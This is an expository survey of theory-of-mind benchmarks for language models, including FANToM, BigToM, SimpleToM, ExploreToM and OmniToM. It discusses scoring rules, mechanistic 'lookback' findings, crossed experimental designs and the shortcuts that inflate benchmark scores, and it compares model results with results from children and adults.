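FANToM has two kinds of questions about knowledge. For answerability questions, the model has to say who could answer a question such as "What is the breed of Linda's dog?", and it isn't told the breed. For information-access questions, it is told the breed and has to say who knows it, so it doesn't have to find the answer first. Each kind has a list version, which tests whether the model can tell how knowledge is distributed among the participants, and a yes-or-no version about each participant, which tests whether it can tell if that holder had access to the information.

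These are the percentages of correct answers from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the best of the models not trained on FANToM, and from graduate students.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-4, reasoning step by step | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this person believe? (two options) | 73.3 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| List everyone who could answer | 37.8 | 51.1 | 90.6 |
| List everyone who knows this | 36.4 | 63.6 | 90.6 |
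| Every question about the same fact | 12.3 | 26.6 | 87.5 |

On the list questions, the models in the study more often included someone who lacked the information than left out someone who had it. Step-by-step reasoning reduced wrong inclusions but made omissions more common in most models.

The last row is FANToM's all-or-nothing score. Kim and colleagues introduced it because all the questions depend on who is aware of the information, and they call success on only some of them "illusory" theory of mind. Each fact has about a dozen questions on average, most of them yes-or-no. Even a model that answered 97% of questions correctly, with random errors, would get all twelve right only about 69% of the time (0.97¹² ≈ 0.69). The comparison with people is also uneven, because the students answered only the belief and list questions and completed just 32 sets.

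Later results depend heavily on the scoring rule. In *XToM* (2025), GPT-4o answered 83.3% to 94.2% of belief questions correctly across versions of FANToM's short conversations in five languages. In Jung and colleagues' tests, an earlier version of GPT-4o scored below 8% under the all-or-nothing rule. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% under the same rule in the recent rerun.

In November 2026, Wang and Zang reported results for Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning effort. They used 100 FANToM conversations, each with a participant who knew one fact and had missed another. They scored answers singly and in pairs, where the model had to be right about both facts. A model that always answered that the participant knew would get half the access questions right when scored singly, but none of the pairs.

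| Question | Single answers (%) | Pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person have this information? | 73.0 | 50.0 |
| Could the person answer the question? | 73.5 | 52.0 |
| What does the person believe? | 84.5 | 70.0 |

Kimi K3 answered all six questions about a person correctly in 35% of conversations. Its pair scores are close to what we would expect if its errors were unrelated (0.73² ≈ 0.53), so it evidently didn't just favour one answer. Kev-4B, answering without a program, got 57.5% of the single information-access questions right but only 21% of the pairs. It probably favoured one answer, since we would expect about 33% if its errors were unrelated.

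Like GPT-4 in 2023, Kimi K3 did better on questions about what someone believed than on questions about who knew what. This is surprising if working out what someone believes requires first working out what they know. In both this test and the GPT-5.5 rerun, the answer options written into the belief questions may have helped.

### How a model uses a statement about who can see whom

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model's answer changes when a story states whether one character can observe another's actions. In the stories, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The question is what Bob believes Carla's container holds. The correct answer is "coffee" if Bob can observe Carla's actions and "unknown" if he can't.

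The model uses a mechanism that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier point in the text beside some content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later point, such as the question. When attention matches the pointer to the address, it brings the payload forward to the later point.

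Suppose the model is asked what Carla believes her own container holds. The model has marked each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. One lookback uses the marks for Carla and her container to find the mark for her drink, "second". Another uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the researchers wrote another story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, for which the right answer was "tea". They copied activity at the final token from that story into the original one. Copying from layers after 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The activity at those layers carried the mark "first" but did not yet carry a word, and the first drink in the original story was beer.

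The sentence about who can see whom adds another lookback, which uses its own mark, called the visibility ID. The researchers took stories in which the answer was "unknown" and copied in the model's internal activity from versions in which the character could see the other's actions. They checked where this changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink.

| Where they copied the activity | Layers at which the answer changed |
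|---|---|
| The sentence about visibility | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither change was enough alone, because the pointer and the address no longer matched. Making both changes restored the match. After layer 31, the information that makes Bob aware of Carla's drink has already reached the question. Prakash and colleagues think this information identifies the character Bob can see, but stories with only two characters can't establish that.

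These stories test only part of the chain from event to action. The text states who can observe whom, so the model doesn't have to infer what Bob can see, whereas GPT-4 had to make that kind of inference with the transparent container. When Bob can't see Carla, he is ignorant rather than mistaken, so he has no earlier belief for the model to retrieve. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also generalises to BigToM, where characters like Tanya start with a belief that may become outdated.

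## Whether the belief is stated or must be inferred

A reader can learn of Alice's belief that the ball is in the box in two ways.

- *Stated:* "Bob moved the ball to the basket while Alice was out. Alice thinks it is in the box."
- *Inferred:* "Alice put the ball in the box. Bob moved it to the basket while she was out."

Alice has the same false belief in both stories. Adding "Alice did not see Bob move the ball" to the second story makes her belief easier to infer by stating that she missed the event, but the story still doesn't state what she thinks.

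### Three meanings of "implicit"

Researchers often call stated beliefs explicit and inferred ones implicit, as *OmniToM* does in its Representation label. But they also use both words to describe questions and responses.

| What the word describes | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| The story | "Alice thinks it is in the box" | The narrator says only that she was out |
| The question | "Where does Alice think the ball is?" | "Where will Alice look for the ball?" |
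| The response | A child answers a question | An experimenter times how long an infant looks |

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) call "John believes the book is in the…" an explicit probe and "John looks for the book in the…" an implicit one. The choice of probe affects the answers of both people and models. By that standard the classic task is usually implicit because, as Bloom and German note, the question is normally where Sally will look.

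Research on infants distinguishes false-belief tests by the response they measure. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) use the term "elicited-response tasks" for tests in which a child answers a direct question about someone's false belief. Other tests measure where or how long infants look, on the assumption that they look longer at events they did not expect. According to Westra, young children consistently fail the tests that require an answer, while infants as young as six months appear to succeed on tests that don't. This distinction is separate from whether a narrator states the belief. A model given a benchmark story that never mentions a character's thoughts must still answer a question, so the benchmark isn't a counterpart of the infant tests that measure looking.

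### Telling children the belief

When a test states a character's belief, the respondent doesn't have to infer it from what the character saw, but still has to keep it separate from what is true. Experiments in which children are told the belief can show which of these demands causes them difficulty.

*Three-year-olds understand belief* (Wellman and Bartsch, 1989) defends a set of experiments in which a child is either told what a character believes or has to infer it. In the simplest task, the child doesn't know where Jane's kitten is, hears that Jane thinks it is in the kitchen, and predicts where she will look. In the explicit false-belief task, the child hears the same thing but also knows that the kitten is somewhere else. In a third task, the child isn't told what Jane believes. What Jane wants is in two places, but she has seen it in only one, and the child has to infer that she will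 look there.

Three-year-olds generally did well on the simplest task and on the one that required an inference. On the explicit false-belief task, they tended to choose the object's real location, even though the experimenter had told them what Jane thought. So inferring a belief from what someone had seen was not their main difficulty. In the inference task, though, the object really was where Jane would look, so the children never had to choose a location where it wasn't.

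Josef Perner objected that a child could pass the simplest task by association, answering "kitchen" because the experimenter had just mentioned Jane and the kitchen together. Wellman and Bartsch accept this, but reply that association should also have produced correct answers on the explicit false-belief task, and it didn't. Their reply isn't decisive, because knowing the real location may have outweighed the association.

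A later review found that stating the belief does help children answer correctly. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled results from many experiments, including 44 conditions in which the experimenter stated the belief or showed it in a picture. This nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 1.92). For children of about three years and eight months, average accuracy would rise from 50% to about 66%. The youngest children improved only from below chance to chance.

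In some of these conditions, the experimenter said "Maxi thinks his chocolate is in the drawer" and then asked where Maxi thought it was. A child could pass by repeating the sentence. Yet the results were much the same as when the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, so the youngest children evidently did not just repeat what they had heard.

### Stating a belief to a language model

Some language models did seem to repeat it. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a benchmark with 5,000 items. GPT-4 filled in 200 story templates, and the researchers combined the sentences in 25 ways so they could add or remove one piece of information at a time.

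In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. Half of the versions state, before the swap, that "Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk." A later question asks what she believes, and this earlier belief is the right answer only if she misses the swap.

Other questions ask what a character will do. For example, Dalia, a photographer, believes her lens is clean, and a child then leaves fingerprints on it. If she hasn't noticed, she will start the photoshoot without cleaning the lens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly.

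| Question | GPT-3.5, belief unstated | GPT-3.5, belief stated | GPT-4, belief unstated | GPT-4, belief stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does she believe? (she saw the change) | 81 | 35 | 99 | 91 |
| What does she believe? (she missed it) | 69 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| What will she do? (she saw the change) | 97 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| What will she do? (she missed it) | 19 | 22 | 81 | 92 |

On the belief questions, the added sentence made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer with the character's old belief, whether or not the character still held it. GPT-3.5 got both versions of a story right 53% of the time without the sentence and 31% of the time with it. All six models in the study shifted in the same direction, though GPT-4 shifted only a little.

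When a sentence stating the character's initial belief was added, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 69% to 95%, which a benchmark with only false-belief items would have recorded as a large improvement. The rise more likely came from the sentence containing the answer than from it making the inference easier, because all the models could already infer the initial belief from what the character had done. When the question was about what the character would do, and repeating the sentence was not enough, GPT-3.5 was right only 22% of the time. In most of these stories, it predicted what someone who knew the truth would do, even though the text stated the character's belief (for example, that Dalia believed the lens was clean).

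GPT-4 was different. Stating the belief raised its accuracy in predicting what a mistaken character would do from 81% to 92%. When it reasoned step by step, it answered both versions of the belief question correctly for 98% of the stories, whether or not the story stated the belief. So the bias towards a stated belief was already disappearing in the best model of 2023.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports tests of two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, on BigToM without the sentence that states the character's initial belief. Both still did clearly worse when the character's belief was false, so that sentence isn't the only reason false beliefs are harder for models.

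Inferred beliefs also vary in how hard they are to infer. BigToM includes stories in which the reader learns what a character did but not what she saw. In one, an octopus opens an oyster, revealing that it has no pearl, and then Mei, a pearl diver, swims down to collect the oyster. The reader has to infer that she still expects a pearl. When the initial belief was stated, people were right about 72% of such false beliefs and 82% of the matching true ones, while GPT-4 was right about 77% and 62%. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the human errors to uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change. The label "inferred" does not distinguish Mei's belief from Alice's.

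### Using a belief that nobody has stated

BigToM stories can leave out what Noor believes, but they normally state whether she noticed the swap. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) object that words like "sees" and "thinks" signal to a model that someone's perspective matters. They also find some of the stories unrealistic, such as one in which a man showing a documentary on a projector doesn't notice a power cut.

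Their own stories have two sentences and avoid such words. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The reader has to realise that nobody can see through the can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories of this kind, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three annotators all judged valid. Each has three questions with two options:

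- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The paper's 2026 version covers 21 models. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the stronger ones.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
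| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Models that reason before answering mostly did better on behaviour and judgment, but GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to current models.

The story is the same for all three questions and never states what Mary knows, so the gap between the columns must come from the questions. In children, Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference between asking what someone thinks and asking where he will look. But the models often failed to use information they could supply when asked for it. In one story, a neighbour watches Emily carry a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, predicted that the neighbour would keep away "upon knowing or suspecting that the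 toolbox contains a venomous snake", although nothing in the story gives the neighbour reason to suspect this.

Gu and colleagues then added the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt, so the mental state was in effect stated rather than inferred. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% on behaviour and 42.2% on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state changed behaviour scores by at most about six points in the three models tested. These models resemble IM and KV, the patients who took a person's belief into account only when the question directed them to it.

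The measured size of the gap may not be accurate. Mary and her counterparts are unaware in every story, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" will score well without inferring anything. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. Matched stories in which Mary looks inside the can would expose such a bias.

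The judgment question is also ambiguous. A model may call Mary's purchase unreasonable because buying mouldy chips is a bad outcome, even if it understands that she couldn't have known. This could explain why several models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores also depend on the test set-up. Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment here. When Saxena and colleagues tested it, the gap between awareness and behaviour was also large, but the judgment score was about half as high.

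### Lies and jokes

A character can state a belief she does not hold. Suppose Alice moves the ball to the basket and tells Bob, "I think it's in the box," and Bob believes her. The story then contains at least three beliefs.

| Belief | How the reader learns of it |
|---|---|
| Alice thinks the ball is in the basket | By inference, because she put it there |
| Bob thinks the ball is in the box | The narrator says that he believed her |
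| Bob thinks Alice thinks the ball is in the box | By inference, because he took her to be honest |

Alice's words describe a belief she doesn't have, so the table omits it. Someone labelling the story by its wording alone would add the belief and mark it as stated.

A joke creates the same mismatch for a different purpose. If Bob looks out at pouring rain and says, "I think it's perfect weather for a picnic," he expects Alice to realise that he thinks the opposite. If she takes him literally, she has a false belief about what he thinks, although he never meant to deceive her.

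The speaker's real belief is implicit in both examples under *OmniToM*'s definition, because the text never states it directly. The definition is less clear about honest speech. If Alice says "I think it's in the box" and means it, a labeller could follow either of two rules.

One rule is to count a belief as stated only when the narrator reports it. Labellers can apply this consistently, but they must then label a belief as inferred even when a character expresses it plainly and honestly. In a benchmark like FANToM, which consists of conversations, hardly any beliefs would count as stated. The other rule also accepts what characters sincerely say about their own beliefs. This is closer to ordinary usage, but labelling a character's belief as stated then requires inferring that the character is sincere.

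*OmniToM* has separate labels for some of the information this choice leaves out. These can record that Bob got his belief from testimony and that the context was deceptive. They fit a joke less well, because the only other context labels are temporal, counterfactual and neutral. It would be simpler to record what a character says separately from what she believes, and to apply the stated-or-inferred label only to the belief.

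Lies would also make a good control for items that state a belief. If Alice puts the ball in the basket and then lies that she thinks it is in the box, a model that repeats whatever belief the text mentions will answer that she thinks it is in the box.

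## Varying the properties independently

In the classic story, Alice is absent and uninformed, and her belief is outdated, false and never stated. These five properties always occur together, so any of them could cause a wrong answer.

A simple regression makes the problem precise. Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability *p*. Its log-odds of being right are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50% and rises as *p* rises. We can treat the log-odds as a baseline *c* plus a contribution from each property:

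ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *c* + *a*A + *u*U + *o*O + *f*F + *i*I

Each capital letter is 1 if the item has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A means that Alice is absent, U that she is uninformed, O that her belief is outdated, F that it is false, and I that the reader has to infer it. The small letters are the effects we want to know.

On a classic item every capital letter is 1, so the score gives only the sum of all six unknowns. The usual true-belief control, in which Alice watches the move, sets A, U, O and F to 0 together, so the difference between the two kinds of item is *a* + *u* + *o* + *f*. If a model gets 90% of the controls and 60% of the classic items right, its log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, and the four effects add up to −1.79. Falsity could account for all of that, or absence could contribute −0.79 and falsity −1, or being uninformed could contribute +1 and falsity −2.79. More items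 of the same two kinds would measure the total more precisely but would not show how much each property contributes.

### Eight versions of one story

Separating the properties requires items that combine them in different ways. In each of these eight versions, the question is where Alice thinks the ball is.

- *Classic:* Alice puts the ball in the box and leaves. Bob moves it to the basket.
- *Watched:* Alice puts the ball in the box and watches Bob move it to the basket.
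- *Phone call:* Alice puts the ball in the box and leaves. Bob moves it to the basket and phones to tell her.
- *Put back:* Alice puts the ball in the box and leaves. Bob moves it to the basket, then back to the box.
- *Lie:* The ball is in the basket. Alice comes in for the first time, and Bob tells her it is in the box.
- *Stated:* Alice puts the ball in the box and leaves. Bob moves it to the basket. Alice still thinks it is in the box.
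- *Nothing moves:* Alice puts the ball in the box and leaves. Bob picks up the empty basket and puts it down again.
- *Two moves:* Alice puts the ball in the box and watches Bob move it to the basket. She leaves, and Bob moves it to a drawer.

In the table, "absent" means Alice is out of the room while Bob handles the ball or the basket. "Uninformed" means she has no true information about the ball's latest move or, if it never moved, about where it is.

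| Version | Absent | Uninformed | Outdated | False | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watched | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Phone call | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Put back | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nothing moves | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

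The table has six rows, just enough to solve for the six unknowns. Comparing the phone call with the watched move gives the effect of absence. Comparing the classic story with the put-back story gives the effect of falsity, and comparing the classic story with the stated version gives the effect of having to infer the belief. The other two effects follow by subtraction. These calculations assume that the effects add together, and six rows provide no extra data to test that assumption. The estimates also require many stories of each kind.

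The two pairs of identical rows can also help detect influences other than the five properties. For example, the phone call and the version in which nothing moves have the same five properties but different right answers. If a model does much better on one of them, the cause must be something else, such as a preference for one of the places.

### What the shortcuts would score

Three simple shortcuts are to name the ball's current place, the first place the text mentions, or the last place it mentions. A fourth is to name the ball's original place if Alice was absent and its current place if she wasn't.

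| Version | Right answer | Current place | First-mentioned | Last-mentioned | Absent means original place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Box | Basket | Box ✓ | Basket | Box ✓ |
| Watched | Basket | Basket ✓ | Box | Basket ✓ | Basket ✓ |
| Phone call | Basket | Basket ✓ | Box | Basket ✓ | Box |
| Put back | Box | Box ✓ | Box ✓ | Box ✓ | Box ✓ |
| Lie | Box | Basket | Basket | Box ✓ | Basket |
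| Stated | Box | Basket | Box ✓ | Box ✓ | Box ✓ |
| Nothing moves | Box | Box ✓ | Box ✓ | Basket | Box ✓ |
| Two moves | Basket | Drawer | Box | Drawer | Box |
| Versions passed | | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the four shortcuts get full marks on the classic story alone, but none passes more than five versions in the whole set. The put-back story helps separate falsity from outdatedness, but every shortcut passes it. Every shortcut fails the story with two moves. In that story, a wrong answer of "drawer" suggests that the model chose the current or last-mentioned place, while "box" suggests that it chose the original one.

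The right answer in this set is "box" five times out of eight, so a model that always answers "box" does as well as the best shortcut. Adding a copy of each story with the box and basket swapped would fix this. The wording of a story can also change whether a shortcut passes it. If Bob "moves it to the basket, then puts it back", the last place mentioned is the basket, so a model that answers with the last place mentioned fails a story it would otherwise pass.

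Adding a third location also guards against perceptual access reasoning, because a person who missed the move then has more than one wrong place to go. With three locations, young children guess at chance between the two empty ones, according to William Fabricius, quoted by Medical Xpress (2021).

Experiments without written stories have used similar precautions. In *Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic social circumstances measured with mobile eye-tracking*, one person either sees or misses someone moving an object to a second box, and the object is then taken away while she isn't looking. Her belief is false in both conditions, but what she saw differs. In *Three-year-olds’ theories of mind in actions and words*, the experimenter always left by the side of the door nearest to where she first put the toy, so a child who just followed her would fail the true-belief trials.

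The rule "absent means original place" is the hardest of the four to exclude, because it resembles good reasoning. De Haan and colleagues recorded an example in which someone moves a flower from *on* a chest to *on* a suitcase, where its owner will see it when he comes back. Claude's reasoning summary described the example as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest.

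A model could also pass all eight versions by naming the last place where Alice saw the ball or heard that it was. But to follow this rule, the model has to track what information reached Alice, which is most of what the task is meant to test. The rule would still fail if Alice knew that Bob was lying. *False-Belief Tasks*, a short note on test design, holds that an item is not evidence of belief tracking if a shortcut solves it. That is too strict for a set of items, because passing both the classic story and the phone call is evidence even though each has a shortcut that solves it.

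### Combinations that cannot occur

Five yes-or-no properties make 32 combinations, but we can't write a story for all of them. If Alice believes what she sees and hears, she can't be informed and still have a false or outdated belief, which rules out 12. In another four, she is uninformed but has a true belief that was never out of date, which takes a lucky guess.

Because of these gaps, Alice is uninformed in the table exactly when her belief is outdated, false or both. A separate effect of being uninformed would therefore look the same as an interaction between outdatedness and falsity, in which their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Only the lucky-guess story could distinguish the two, and it is strange enough to cause errors of its own.

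Other combinations are possible but contrived. If Alice is in the room and still misses the move, something has to distract her. If she watches the move and the story then includes the sentence "Alice thinks the ball is in the basket", that sentence is true but odd, because a writer would normally use "knows".

### A fully crossed design

Trott and colleagues used stories in which four properties vary independently. In one of the 12 scenarios, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Each property has two values, and each scenario has one version for every combination, which gives 16 versions per scenario and 192 passages in all.

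| Property | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge state | David watches Marta move the wine | David is out when she moves it |
| Knowledge cue | "David thinks the wine is in the…" | "David goes to get the wine from the…" |
| First mention | The garage | The fridge |
| Most recent mention | The garage | The fridge |

David goes out for snacks and returns in both knowledge states, so his leaving is not a clue. Naming the current, first-mentioned or last-mentioned place gives the right answer exactly half the time. A model could still succeed by tracking only whether David was absent during the move, because his belief is false exactly when he was. He is also uninformed in the same cases where his belief is outdated and false. The regression can separate the effects of wording and order from these properties, but it can't separate the properties from one another.

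The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two places as the next word, rather than asking it for an answer. They used the log-odds of the starting place against the final one. For each of 41 open-weight models, they tested whether a regression predicted these log-odds significantly better when it included knowledge state. After a correction for multiple tests, it did for 14 models, all with an effect in the right direction.

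Sensitivity is a weak criterion, because a model can favour the garage in every story and still count as sensitive if it favours the garage less when David has watched the move. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%. The 613 people who each completed one passage were right 82.7% of the time. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points in accuracy. Seven larger open models were all sensitive to knowledge state, but the best scored 73.4%. None of these models is a current frontier model, and none could reason in writing before choosing.

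The crossed design also revealed an effect that a classic item would hide. Both people and models chose the starting place more often after "David thinks" than after "David goes to get", whether or not he had seen the move. For people, "thinks" multiplied the odds of choosing the starting place by about 2.8. This effect in people fell in the middle of the models' range, whereas knowledge state affected people more than it affected any model. Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks A" weakly implies that A is false, and that models can learn this association from text.

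Crossing the properties also lets researchers measure how much a model relies on a shortcut. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Qwen2.5-3B did well overall on the stories about two painters. But its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when the painter whom the character had seen acted last, so it was partly repeating the last colour mentioned. A 3-billion-parameter model also got 94% on second-order items that mentioned only one colour and 28% on items that mentioned two.

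### When one property reverses another's effect

If the word "thinks" pushes answers towards the starting place, it should raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones. A regression that gives "thinks" a single effect on accuracy would partly average the gain and the loss away. It needs an interaction term:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *c* + *f*F + *t*T + *x*FT

Here T is 1 if the sentence uses "thinks", and *x* is the extra contribution when the belief is also false. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) fitted a regression of this kind, with further terms for model size and training, to the results of 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages. They found a strong interaction of 2.07. The percentages below are for OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining, each based on 48 passages. The last row averages the four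 kinds of passage with equal weight.

| Belief and wording | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, "goes to get" | 25.0 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| False, "thinks" | 29.2 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| True, "goes to get" | 77.1 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| True, "thinks" | 75.0 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |
| Average | 51.6 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |

Average scores rise steadily with model size, but the 13B model is right 94% of the time about what a mistaken character thinks and 19% of the time about what a well-informed one thinks. It would look nearly perfect on a benchmark made up only of false-belief questions that use "think".

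Among the OLMo models, accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks" falls as size increases and then partly recovers. This resembles the dip in children's true-belief scores at ages four and five that Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues reported in *True or False*, but four models are too few to establish a curve.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used OLMo 2 7B Instruct to test whether the wording causes the errors. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between passages with "thinks" and the same passages with an action verb, excluding the scenario being tested. When they added this average difference to the model's activity on passages with an action verb, accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the wording affects its answer, although the comparison covers only a few verb phrases.

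Instruction tuning reduced the models' difficulty with false beliefs when the sentence used an action verb, but training for reasoning increased it. The second result is only weak evidence of how reasoning models perform in use, because the test measured the probability of the next word without letting the models reason first.

### How the pattern develops during training

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, from June 2026, tested OLMo 2 and an older family, Pythia, on the same passages at different points in their training. Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed around chance. So did the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, and they did so late in pretraining, so neither size nor quantity of text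 was enough alone.

Late in the 13B model's pretraining, accuracy suddenly dropped on true beliefs with "thinks" and rose on false beliefs with an action verb. These changes would partly cancel out in an overall score. Later training improved the model most on false beliefs with an action verb, where the wording gives no hint that the character is wrong.

The researchers then changed only the person in the final sentence. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows it is in the fridge. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13B model tended to favour the garage. It leaned further towards the garage when David had missed the move, although the sentence wasn't about him. In the regression, "thinks" had more than twice the effect of what David knew. Since Marta is never mistaken, these errors can't come from a difficulty with false beliefs.

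The same model could usually report where the object started and ended up, and it learned to do this before it made progress on beliefs. It could also name the person who moved the object, but when asked who had put the object in its original location, it tended to name the mover again. A model that gets David's belief right but confuses who put the wine where may be relying on several partial cues rather than a coherent account of the events.

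### Searching for hard stories

The 192 passages vary a few properties thoroughly, but their stories are much the same. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead presents ExploreToM, a program that generates varied sequences of events and searches for ones that are difficult for a given model.

A story in ExploreToM is a list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, salting an apple or telling someone a fact in private. Each action is code that updates the state of the world, each character's beliefs about it, and their beliefs about one another's beliefs. The program can therefore compute the right answers without a language model. A human check confirmed 99 of 100 answers.

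The search builds stories three actions at a time and gives each unfinished story *s* a cost:

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

Here *g*(*s*) is the target model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and *h*(*s*) is a small penalty if random continuations rarely meet the user's requirements, such as having three characters. The A* search prioritizes stories with a low sum of these two values, which are the ones the model gets wrong.

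ExploreToM can also produce some of the contrived combinations by separating whether a character is present from whether she is informed. She can secretly watch an event, so that she knows about it while the others assume she doesn't. She can also be in the room but miss the event because she is distracted by her phone.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. On the hardest types of story, accuracy on first-order questions was as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. The search kept the stories that each model failed, so these figures don't estimate the models' ordinary ability. On a random sample of questions from all the story types, again using stories built against the model being tested, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%.

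Much of the difficulty had little to do with conflicting beliefs. Sclar and colleagues label a question "interesting" if its answer depends on which character it is about. GPT-4o got 58% of the interesting questions right but only 37% of the others, which a model can answer just by following the events. Llama's scores were 49% and 31%.

Generating stories at random would have been a poor alternative. When Sclar and colleagues sampled stories using only the actions in ToMi, between 78% and 87% contained no interesting question, depending on the number of characters and moves. But ExploreToM's search for failures doesn't balance the properties either, so a low score can't be broken down by property as it could in a crossed design.

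### Shortcuts that survive in benchmarks

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, checked eight benchmarks for shortcuts. They gave a language model some items with their answers and asked it to propose simple rules. They wrote each rule as a short program and tested it on other items. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. Four of the eight benchmarks (ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM) had shortcuts by this test or by a second test for telltale wording.

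Two simple rules together score 87% on ExploreToM. One answers questions about rooms with the only room the story mentions or the one it emphasizes most, and the other answers questions about containers with the last container mentioned. Adding a rule for questions about the beginning of the story raises the score to 91%. A few lines of code can therefore do well on a benchmark that is difficult for language models. Selecting items that a model gets wrong removes only the shortcuts that model uses.

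Some of the other rules are weaker evidence against the benchmarks than they seem. Two rules score 75% on ToMi by naming the last container for questions with "really" or "now" and the first one for questions with "beginning". These questions are the reality and memory controls, and naming those containers is the correct way to answer them. The 75% score is therefore better evidence against averaging control questions with belief questions than against the belief questions themselves. On FANToM, answering that a person knows a fact whenever her name appears in the relevant part of the conversation is right 85% of the time, but looking for her name is close to checking whether she was there.

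The rule for Hi-ToM is a more serious problem. Naming the place where the object was when the outermost character (the first one named in the question) left gives the right answer to 99% of third- and fourth-order questions, without considering anyone else in the chain. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on questions up to third order raised the score of a model with only half a billion parameters from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions. The model may have learned to reason about nested beliefs, but it could have reached that score with the rule.

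The evidence on whether training with ExploreToM teaches more than shortcuts is mixed. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM. The models' scores on it rose to between 93% and 96%, but their scores on Hi-ToM fell by six to ten points. Sclar and colleagues had trained Llama-3.1-8B on their own selection of ExploreToM stories, balanced across story types, and its Hi-ToM score rose from 30% to 59%. The base models and the training sets both differed, so the two studies don't show which difference caused the opposite results. Hi-ToM scores are also weak evidence here, because the benchmark has a shortcut of its own and many faulty labels at fourth order.

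## Labelling every belief in a story: the OmniToM benchmark

In a crossed design, researchers set the properties of one belief before writing the story. They can also start from existing stories and label every belief in them, as Adam Bawatneh and colleagues at the University of Central Florida did in *OmniToM* (published in May 2026 and since revised). The benchmark has 895 short stories and 22,343 belief propositions, each with seven labels.

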